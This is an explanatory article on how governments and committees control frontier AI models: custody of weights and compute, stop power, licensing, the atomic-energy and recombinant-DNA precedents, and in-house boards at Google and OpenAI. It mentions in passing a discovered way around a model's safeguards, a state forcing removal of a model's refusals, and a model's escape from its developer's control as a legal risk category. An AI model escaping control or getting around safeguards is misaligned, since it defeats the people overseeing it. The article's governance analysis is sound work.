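# Government custody and oversight committees for powerful AI systems

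## What custody and oversight mean for an AI system

A government has custody of an artificial intelligence (AI) system when it has practical control over the system's files, the computers that run it and who may use it, whoever owns the company that made it. Oversight is a looser relation. An oversight body is a board, committee, institute or agency that judges how a developer or government handles AI and is outside the chain of command of the people it judges. Both terms apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known come from American companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

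Governments took an interest in these models mainly for reasons of national security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the fear that future models will help malicious people make cyberweapons and even biological weapons. A government with that fear can take custody of a model, appoint experts and officials to oversee it, or leave it with its developers under conditions. In each case, the government may use its control mainly for its own ends, so how much control it has and how much the public benefits need to be examined separately.

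### What there is to take hold of

A working AI model depends on weights, computers, staff and a channel to its users. These are often in different places and controlled by different parties, so a bailiff could not seize a model the way he seizes a ship.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored in a file. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so RAND, an American research organisation, warned in 2024 that someone who stole a developer's weights could abuse the model almost without restraint.

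The weights do nothing until they are run on computers. Running the largest models has usually required clusters of specialised chips with very fast links between them, as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains, although newer designs that activate only part of the model for each query are loosening that requirement. A cluster of 100,000 such chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Installations of that size are hard to hide, so the computers are the easiest part of an AI system for a state to find. They are also the part least specific to that system, because a data centre without the weights holds only processors, and it often belongs to a cloud company rather than the developer.

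Know-how is harder for a government to collect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers, with the techniques behind them, which are scattered through code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. Even if a government takes the documents, the researchers can resign. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who has done a few years of technical work at a frontier laboratory, is a thought experiment in which a state forces its way to a model step by step. The first model the state obtains falls behind the frontier within a quarter because newer models overtake it. Later the state compels the company to remove the refusals from a newer model. Staff then slow down, senior researchers leave, and the company eventually loses its place at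 the frontier. But jhallard also notes that as laboratories automate their own research, they depend on fewer people, and that a company run by fifteen executives is easier to coerce than one that needs two hundred irreplaceable scientists.

The remaining way for a state to control a model is through access to it. A developer that runs a model on machines under its own control can monitor use, limit it, update the safeguards and cut a customer off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these controls over a copy once someone has downloaded the weights. A state can therefore govern a hosted model by giving the developer orders about its users, without handling the weights. It has no comparable control over an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

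Together, these facts mean that custody is normally partial. A ministry that obtained a copy of the weights by court order would not be able to run the model. If it rented the machines, it could run the model but perhaps not improve it. The company would still have the original weights and would go on selling the model.

### Ownership and control

Ownership is legal title to a company or its assets. Control is the ability to decide what a model does and who may use it, and a state can have a lot of control without owning any shares. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to supply its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

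A government can gain even more control by controlling supplies. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president direct industry for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials and services. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises the possibility that a president could use it to monopolise computing power for a government project. AI companies would then remain privately owned but could no longer train frontier models.

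A government can also own shares in an AI company without controlling it. Shares bring a claim on profits and usually some votes, but a government with a tenth of the stock and no board seat may learn of a new model only when the public does. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel and that President Trump has shown interest in stakes in AI laboratories. Buying such a stake would not by itself determine who approves a model's release.

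The word "nationalisation", which means transferring a company or its key assets to state ownership, often misdirects the debate. The Cairo Review focuses instead on who has custody, who may release a model, who controls access and who makes the final decision. It uses "soft nationalisation" to describe growing state control through contracts, orders and conditions that leave ownership unchanged. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) claims that states have brought every technology of real military importance under their authority, and that each time they wanted control over strategic uses rather than ownership of the science. The claim about every technology may be too broad, but the distinction between control and ownership holds. A government that mainly wants to protect a model from foreign hackers, or to use it in its own intelligence service, has little need for the company's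 profits.

### Stop power and capture

An oversight body can have extensive information about an AI system but no power to change anything. Stop power is legal or contractual authority to halt a model's training, release or operation. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) treat stop power as necessary for control, so somebody who can only warn, audit or publish does not have control. They also distinguish technical control, which exists if people can in fact halt the system, from institutional control, which exists if an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to order the halt.

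In November 2026, an expert panel convened by California's governor recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wanted developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Without that demonstration, officials might order a shutdown that the company is unable to carry out.

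A body with the power to intervene may not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial supervisor, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They treat the ability to stop a system as unproven until someone has used or tested it. That standard is hard to meet in a young field, where often nobody will have stopped anything yet.

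An oversight body is captured when it comes to serve those it oversees, or the politicians who appoint it. This can happen without bribery. A staff member of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, because they want the laboratories to keep working with them. The California panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, so that no company chooses its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. The test also applies to governments, since an auditor hired and paid by a ministry may have to please the minister instead of the company.

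### From advice to ownership

Suppose a private company has trained a model called Heron, and the company's tests suggest that Heron can break into corporate networks without human help. The custody and oversight arrangement in force determines who decides whether to release Heron to the public.

Under an advisory arrangement, a committee of experts reviews the test results and recommends a delay, but the company decides and may still release Heron immediately.

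Under voluntary testing, the company lends Heron to a government institute before launch. The testers may find a weakness and the company may fix it, but the company still decides whether to lend the model and whether to release it. In practice, a government can make it hard for a company to refuse. A US executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day channel for early access, yet The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect to see their models in advance. By October, Conner (2026) was calling a federal framework "licensing" in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, though the administration had not published the framework's text.

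Under mandatory review, the company must submit Heron for testing and wait for the results. It then decides whether to release the model, unless the law also lets somebody object. That power to object can be narrow, as in a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Outside evaluators would review developers regularly, but the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to block the model. For Heron, the judge would decide whether the likely break-ins could do enough harm to meet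 that threshold, and if they couldn't, the decision to release it would stay with the company.

Licensing reverses the default by forbidding the release of Heron until an authority approves it. If the authority is slow to respond, the company has to wait, even if it has a good case for release.

Operational control means that officials hold the weights or run the machines, and decide who uses Heron and for what. The company may still own the model, employ the engineers and send invoices. Release is up to the officials, who may never consider it because a model that breaks into networks is also useful to an intelligence service.

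Under state ownership, the decision passes to whoever the state puts in charge, which could be a minister, an appointed board, or the existing managers. A government that buys the company but lets its managers carry on as before can have less say over Heron than if it had only held the weights.

One country can have several of these arrangements at once. In November 2026, the US federal government relied largely on voluntary safeguards, while California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

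### Where a body gets its authority

Two bodies with identical powers can differ greatly in how long they keep them. That depends on the act that created the power.

| Source of authority | Whom it binds | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Company charter | The company and its directors | Whoever may amend the charter, usually directors and shareholders |
| Contract | The parties that signed | Either party when the term ends, or sooner if the terms allow |
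| Condition of funding | Those who take the money | The funder, by changing the terms; the recipient, by declining the money |
| Executive order | Government agencies, and companies where a statute already permits it | The president or a successor, by signature |
| Statute | Everyone within its scope | The legislature, by passing another statute; a court, if the statute is unlawful |
| Emergency power | Those whom the underlying statute covers | The executive that invoked it; the legislature, often only over a veto |

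Charters and contracts are attractive because they do not require a legislature to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want outside supervisors to begin with a contract, but they expect the arrangement to need legislation if it is to last. A supervisor whose contract is soon up for renewal has a motive to be agreeable. Funding conditions are also weak, because a rich developer can do without the grant.

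Executive rules can be made and revoked quickly. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required companies that trained large models to share safety-test results with the US government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes it as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development, and the next administration revoked it. However, the statute that authorizes a rule can remain in force after the rule is revoked. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and its successor rescinded the rule that May, before the main obligations took effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 remained in force and supplied the authority for the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

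Statutes are slow to pass. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, which a minority can use to block it, and that overriding a president's veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. The same hurdles make a statute hard to repeal once passed. They protect an agency's budget less, and an agency without money for staff cannot use its powers.

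Emergency powers are statutory powers that the government can use only after an official declares that the conditions for them exist. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the US government could stop a company from moving its funds, equipment or model weights abroad if it found an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from outside the country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that the government can take this step or change export controls without the approval of Congress, but needs that approval for expropriation. The Commerce Department sent its letter about the June 2026 controls on 12 June, and foreign users regained access to the more widely used of the two models 19 days later, on 1 July.

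### Control and the public good

"Public good", in a modest sense, can mean benefit and protection for people beyond the officials and owners in charge. State control may provide this. If a government holds Heron's weights securely, criminals cannot use them, and everyone with a bank account benefits. But with equally complete custody, the same government could use Heron to watch its own citizens, or reserve it for the security services and leave hospitals without a tool that would have found the security holes in their networks.

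Governments also have their own interests. As Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, they regulate companies on which they depend for their operations and sometimes for investments and taxes. Protective measures can also harm people nobody consulted. The June 2026 order reportedly followed the discovery of a way around a model's safeguards, which is a serious reason, but it also left businesses and government users in allied countries without a service they had paid for, with no warning. Private control offers no better guarantee, since a company's directors answer first to its owners, and fears about concentrated power apply to companies as well as governments.

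### Six questions

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts proposals by why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. For an existing or proposed body, "who" and "how" need more detail, because a committee can have distinguished members and a fine mandate while the person it criticises still has the power to dismiss it. Both can be broken down into six questions that apply to a company's safety board as well as a ministry.

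1. Who sits on the body, and who picks them? Expertise matters here, and so does the next job that a member hopes for.
2. What act gives it power? A charter, a contract and a statute may use the same words and last for very different times.
3. What can it see? A published summary tells a body less than the test logs do, and the logs less than continuing access to the model and its engineers.
4. What can it stop? Authority over release comes too late if the danger lies in training or in a company's internal use, and no authority can recall weights that the public has already downloaded.
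5. Who can overrule or dismiss it? An override that must be published, with reasons, constrains the person who makes it more than one that stays private.
6. To whom does it answer? Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the duty to explain a decision from the prospect of consequences when the decision was bad. A body may owe the first to a legislature, a court or the public and face the second from nobody.

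## Two precedents: atomic energy and recombinant DNA

The United States has already had to decide who should control two technologies that alarmed some of their inventors. In 1946 Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly under a civilian commission. In the 1970s the government let laboratories run their own recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, but it attached safety rules to its grants and asked a committee of experts to help write and apply them.

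### Military or civilian control

The US Army ran the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, so in 1945 it held the weapons, the factories and most of the secrets. The May-Johnson bill would have let serving officers sit on the governing board of a new atomic agency and fill its two top executive posts. According to a writer of the time quoted in the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), many scientists objected because they expected arbitrary decisions and a bureaucracy that did not understand their work, and a few people doubted that armed forces trained to obey would respond to the public will. The officers could point to the Manhattan Project's success.

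Lawmakers rejected the bill in favour of one from Senator Brien McMahon, which the US Congress passed as the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissile material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that can release a lot of energy through a nuclear chain reaction. The commission also became the sole owner of every plant that could make enough of that material for a bomb within a reasonable time, though private companies could run those plants under contract.

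Congress also gave the commission control of information. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The definition applied wherever the data came from, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home could be holding a government secret. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it.

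This nationalisation displaced few owners, so it was less drastic than it looks. The government had paid for the Manhattan Project, and most of what the commission received came from the army. Congress also wrote public purposes into the law, including a higher standard of living, free competition and world peace. However, it made them all subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security", so defence would take priority if the aims conflicted.

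### The commission and the bodies around it

The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They worked full time and could hold no other job. They could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which had to be renewed at least once a year.

The president also chose nine civilians for a General Advisory Committee on scientific and technical matters. They met at least four times a year and picked their own chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. According to *Atomic Shield*, an official history by Hewlett and Duncan, physical scientists dominated the committee so completely that the commission soon saw the need for a separate committee on the life sciences. The lack of life scientists was a serious gap because the commission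 was responsible for protecting people from radiation.

A Military Liaison Committee represented the armed forces. The commission had to consult it on anything the committee considered military and keep it fully informed. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to the secretaries of war and the navy, either of whom could take the dispute to the president. The scientific advisers could advise the commission, but Congress gave them no way to appeal if the commission or the president disagreed.

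Congress oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and all atomic legislation passed through it. The committee could summon witnesses and hire its own experts, which helps explain why people now propose a joint congressional committee on AI. A few legislators can learn enough about a secret programme to ask good questions, but they may also grow attached to it, and the public has little means of telling whether this has happened.

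### How the armed forces got the bombs

The army handed its stockpile of atomic weapons to the commission in the last weeks of 1946. When Truman received a briefing in April 1947, the written report left the number of weapons blank, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told him the figure aloud. The stockpile held about 13 weapons, none of them assembled.

The armed forces wanted the weapons back almost at once. The Department of Defense records that in May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee defined custody as accounting for, guarding, inspecting and repairing the weapons, and making them available for training and scientific study. General Kenneth Nichols, who argued the military's case, wanted a single chain of command from the president to the unit that would drop the bomb. He also thought troops could not rely on a weapon they had never handled. Norris Bradbury, the director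 of Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that the specialists who inspected them also learned how to improve them.

Truman sided with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and publicly described custody of atomic weapons as "the proper function of the civil authorities". But by 1950 the commission's custody was limited in practice. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the commission had eleven staff and the armed forces had about 500, who inspected and maintained the weapons under the commission's supervision. The commission didn't have enough people to do this work itself and had no plan to find them. In 1951 at least one commissioner thought its custody was "an empty concept".

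The formal transfer then happened in stages. In 1950, after war broke out in Korea, Truman let the armed forces store bombs in Britain, on Guam and on aircraft carriers, but the commission kept the nuclear cores in the United States. In April 1951 he decided to hand over a small number of complete weapons. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, heard of the request indirectly, and when he telephoned the White House he learned that Truman had already decided. In September 1952 Truman agreed that the Defense Department should hold all weapons abroad and as many at home as military readiness required.

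President Eisenhower extended the transfers but in 1955 kept back the largest weapons, those with yields above 600 kilotons. Commission custodians lived on military bases and stored the cores of these weapons in rooms they controlled. No one could insert a core into a bomb unless a custodian agreed and was present. The arrangement had major weaknesses, though. A commander who judged that there was an emergency could load the weapons onto aircraft, and the custodians depended mostly on military networks to reach their own headquarters. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson told the commission in 1956 that this dual custody served no real purpose. By 1959 the Defense Department had full custody of every weapon at the armed forces' storage sites.

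None of this required Congress to amend the 1946 act, which let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "from time to time". Two presidents used that clause until military custody, originally the exception, became the rule. Civilian control survived in the president's authority over the weapons' use. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, distinguishes custody from use and notes that the armed forces came to hold nearly all the weapons but could not use them without the president's authorization. That safeguard depends on whoever is president, and the commission had no part in it.

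### The hydrogen bomb decision

In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether the United States should respond with an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "super". This weapon would use an atomic bomb to ignite a far larger explosion in deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Eight of the committee's nine members met in late October, and all eight opposed an all-out effort.

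In the same report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) supported work on other nuclear weapons. It urged the commission to study how to make more fissile material and to develop atomic bombs for the battlefield. It gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but the members were troubled that its power had no natural limit. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be built. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to renounce it on ethical grounds and to invite other nations to make the same pledge. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

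The commission itself was split. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to Truman, Lilienthal and two colleagues advised against proceeding. Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and, if that failed, to develop the bomb with the military's agreement. Much of the disagreement was about deterrence. The advisers believed that a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs could be used to respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb with comparable effect. Dean argued that renouncing the weapon could give the Soviet Union a monopoly and would unsettle America's allies in Western Europe.

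In Congress, by contrast, the people with a legal duty to scrutinise the hydrogen bomb programme had become some of its keenest supporters. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee toured the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos and came back eager for an immediate, top-priority programme. McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee, pressed the president for a crash effort. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman's complaint that he was being "blitzed" by the military.

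On 31 January 1950 Truman directed the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). He also told it to set the programme's scale and pace jointly with the Defense Department, according to *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a later memorandum by Foster, the acting defense secretary. The civilian agency therefore no longer decided the pace alone.

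The advisers had warned that Truman could not authorise research and postpone the real decision, because nobody could establish whether the bomb worked without building and exploding one. Officials also questioned whether a programme to test feasibility would prejudge the more fundamental decisions, in a document quoted in *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's strategic review that Truman ordered the same day. If an oversight body can rule only on deployment, the important choice may have been made years earlier, when the laboratory research was funded.

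York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged the advisers' opposition basically correct in hindsight. But the Soviet Union later built the weapon, and nobody can know how Stalin would have responded if the United States had renounced it. The procedure is easier to judge. An elected president heard the advice and rejected it, as the law allowed, but the public heard the decision without the arguments. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for an informed public statement, and its own report stayed secret until the 1970s.

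Truman said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The United States had already offered a plan, based on the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants and leave nations only the safer activities. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of it to the United Nations and added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the talks stalled. In November 1949 a group of scientists at the Brookhaven laboratory still thought the original proposals sound, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), while Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners who opposed the hydrogen bomb, believed the Soviet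 test had made the Baruch plan outdated. International custody would have been easiest to arrange while the United States was the only country with anything to hand over.

### What happened to the chief adviser

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with access to secrets. In December 1953 the commission, now under Strauss, suspended his security clearance. The letter of charges came from its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had argued for military custody in 1948. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past associations with communists, but Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb, even after the president had approved it.

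A three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954 and voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The commissioners agreed by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting. The majority based their opinion on Oppenheimer's character and associations and denied any wish to punish him for his advice, but many scientists didn't believe them. *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, an encyclopedia entry, also says that his opposition to the H-bomb project raised questions about his loyalty and contributed to the loss of his clearance.

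The damage to independent advice is plausible but hard to measure, since nobody records the objections that advisers keep to themselves. The General Advisory Committee continued to meet, but every member now knew that their past arguments could be used as evidence of disloyalty. Members' fixed terms did not protect their clearances, and an adviser without a clearance could not read the papers. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary vacated the 1954 decision because of flaws in the process.

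### Promoting and regulating

Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 so that private companies could own nuclear reactors under licence. The Atomic Energy Commission then had to both encourage a nuclear power industry and protect the public from its hazards. These duties conflicted whenever a safety requirement delayed a reactor or made it more expensive. The same five commissioners were responsible for both, and a strict safety ruling would make their effort to promote the industry look like a failure.

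The conflict became visible in the early 1970s, during long public hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core after a pipe breaks. Some of the commission's own experts doubted that its safety criteria were adequate, and critics asked how an agency that wanted more reactors could judge such doubts fairly. The 1973 oil crisis gave the government another reason for change, because it wanted a single agency to develop new energy sources. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research, promotion and weapons production to an Energy Research and Development Administration, which soon became part of the Department of Energy.

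The Joint Committee had a similar problem. Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* says it played a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy. The committee lasted until 1977, after which several congressional committees shared the subject. Separating regulation from promotion gave the regulator a clearer duty but did not protect it from pressure. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear power.

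### The pause in gene splicing

By 1973 biologists could cut a piece of DNA from one organism, join it to a small loop of DNA that copies itself, and put the result into bacteria, which multiplied it. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some scientists worried that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and colonise people.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. The pause had no legal force, but biologists seem to have kept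 to it. It was narrow and temporary, and several of the letter's signers worked with recombinant DNA themselves.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant working with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do under any precautions then available.

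Asilomar's reputation as a model of scientific self-restraint is partly deserved, because the researchers delayed their own work before anyone had shown that it harmed people. But the organisers left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. This made agreement easier, though it also meant that specialists in one field chose which dangers the meeting would discuss.

### Power through research grants

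The NIH committee, later known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, first met immediately after Asilomar and turned the meeting's principles into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976. The committee advised the NIH director, who could withhold money from institutions that violated the guidelines. The guidelines were not regulations, and the committee could not fine or prosecute anyone. Later versions covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took NIH money for such research, including experiments funded by others.

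Losing NIH funding was a serious threat to a university. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy using recombinant DNA, which his university had not approved for that purpose. NIH took away some of his grants. The sanction worked because Cline needed the money, so it could not have constrained a researcher who did not need NIH funding.

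Most biotechnology companies did not rely on NIH funding, so the agency's recombinant DNA guidelines did not bind them. Genentech, founded in 1976, was financed by private investors. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to everyone, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them and partly because fears about the research were fading. NIH instead offered companies a voluntary scheme that protected trade secrets. Several firms submitted plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee because its approval reassured investors and neighbours and made legislation less likely, but they could have stopped at any time.

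NIH could impose its rules only as a condition of its grants, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research by law. In 1976, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for this research, the city council imposed a temporary halt and asked a panel of residents to study the risks. The panel heard from scientists on both sides and concluded that the research could go ahead under somewhat stricter rules than NIH's. In 1977, the council made those rules binding on everyone in the city. Companies still came to Cambridge, which later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. One city is weak evidence about regulation in general, but this case counts against the claim that ordinary residents cannot handle a technical question.

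The national committee broadened more slowly. It began as a group of scientists and soon added a political scientist and an ethicist. At the end of 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, enlarged it to 25 members, adding people with knowledge of law, public health, the environment and public attitudes. Local biosafety committees, which supervised the work at each institution, also had to include outsiders. The new members could ask questions in open meetings, but NIH kept the power to cut off money. Because NIH was also paying for the research, it had the same conflict between promoting and regulating as the Atomic Energy Commission, on a smaller scale.

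### How the committee ended

Experience suggested that most gene splicing was safer than people had feared, and NIH relaxed the guidelines repeatedly from 1978 onwards until most experiments needed no national review. The committee later also reviewed human gene therapy. It debated proposed trials in public and approved the first authorised trial before it began in 1990. But each trial also needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and had statutory authority that covered private companies.

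In 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee as redundant. After objections he kept it, but in 1997 he removed its power to approve trials and left it to discuss new ones. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. It then emerged that investigators across the field had not reported many serious side effects to NIH, although they were supposed to. The committee had reviewed Gelsinger's trial before losing its approval power, so keeping that power would not necessarily have saved him. But the case does show that a reporting duty is weak if nobody checks the reports.

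NIH limited the committee's review of gene therapy trials to exceptional cases in 2016 and ended it in 2019, when it renamed the committee and gave it a broader advisory task. The agency's director was able to make these changes without a vote in Congress. Supporters could reasonably say that the committee was temporary and had done its work.

### The six questions

The answers for the two bodies differ most on the source of their power and on what each could stop.

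| Question | Atomic Energy Commission | Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits, and who picks them? | Five full-time civilians; the president, with the Senate's consent | Part-time scientists, later joined by non-scientists; NIH and its parent department |
| What gives it power? | A statute | Conditions on research grants |
| What can it see? | Its own plants and laboratories, and licensed activities it may inspect | Proposals from grant recipients, and whatever firms volunteer |
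| What can it stop? | Private production of fissile material and weapons | Funded experiments, through the NIH director; no private ones |
| Who can overrule or dismiss it? | The president on weapons, but he can dismiss a commissioner only for cause; Congress can abolish the agency | The NIH director can reject its advice or change its role |
| To whom does it answer? | The president and the Joint Committee, largely in secret | The NIH director, mostly in open meetings |

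The Atomic Energy Commission had far more power than the DNA committee, yet it could not keep custody of the weapons or prevent a programme that most of its members opposed. The DNA committee had no power to compel anyone, but most researchers followed its rules for some years. This was partly because biologists had helped to write the rules and expected to keep working under them, while the commission faced a president and a military establishment that had to plan for war.

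### Where AI differs

Fissile material is scarce, and each piece can be in only one place at a time. When the commission sent a nuclear core to Guam, the core was no longer in New Mexico, and both sides could sign for it. The slow handover of the bombs left a record of numbers, places and dates. Model weights can be copied, so the developer and several agencies could have complete copies at once, and a thief could take another without anything going missing.

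Before Congress passed the law in 1946, the government already owned the plants and the stockpile, and it had employed the leading scientists during the war, directly or through contractors. Today private companies own the best models and much of the computing infrastructure, and they employ many of the people who understand the models. To run the "Manhattan Project" for AI that some people call for, the government would therefore have to buy, commandeer or duplicate what the Atomic Energy Commission inherited. The secrecy rules would also be harder to copy, since researchers have already published many of the basic methods of modern AI.

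Grant conditions would have little effect on frontier developers, which resemble Genentech more than a university department. The DNA committee could also recruit university experts who had no stake in the experiment under review. An AI committee that wants people with recent experience of frontier models will have to recruit many of them from the companies it oversees, or from people who may want to work there next.

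## Oversight bodies inside AI companies

Some frontier developers have set up their own oversight bodies, though no grant conditions bind them. An in-house body can in principle read the test logs and question the engineers, which few outsiders can do. But the company sets the body's powers and may later change them. Google gave its ethics council no power, while OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, and Anthropic lets a trust choose most of its directors.

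### Google's ethics council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The year before, thousands of employees had protested against the company's work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google had responded with a set of ethical principles. The council was supposed to advise on hard cases under those principles, such as facial recognition.

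The council's eight members were a philosopher, a behavioural economist, a mathematician, two computer scientists, a former deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions. It did not promise to show the council any particular product, follow its advice, or give reasons for rejecting it.

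The economist withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition against James because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council, which had not yet met.

The council's lack of any legal footing mattered more than the choice of members, which people often blame. Almost any panel with a wide range of political views would have included somebody whom part of the staff could not accept. The NIH committee also had members who disagreed sharply, but a cabinet secretary had appointed them, and researchers could not dissolve the committee by complaining. Google had created its council with a blog post and could end it the same way. Petitioners with no formal role had more influence over Google than the council ever did.

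### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, which the non-profit's directors controlled. Their legal duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and OpenAI warned investors that the mission came before their returns. The directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote without consulting shareholders.

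On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, directors with complete legal authority over the company knew less about its most important product than its managers did.

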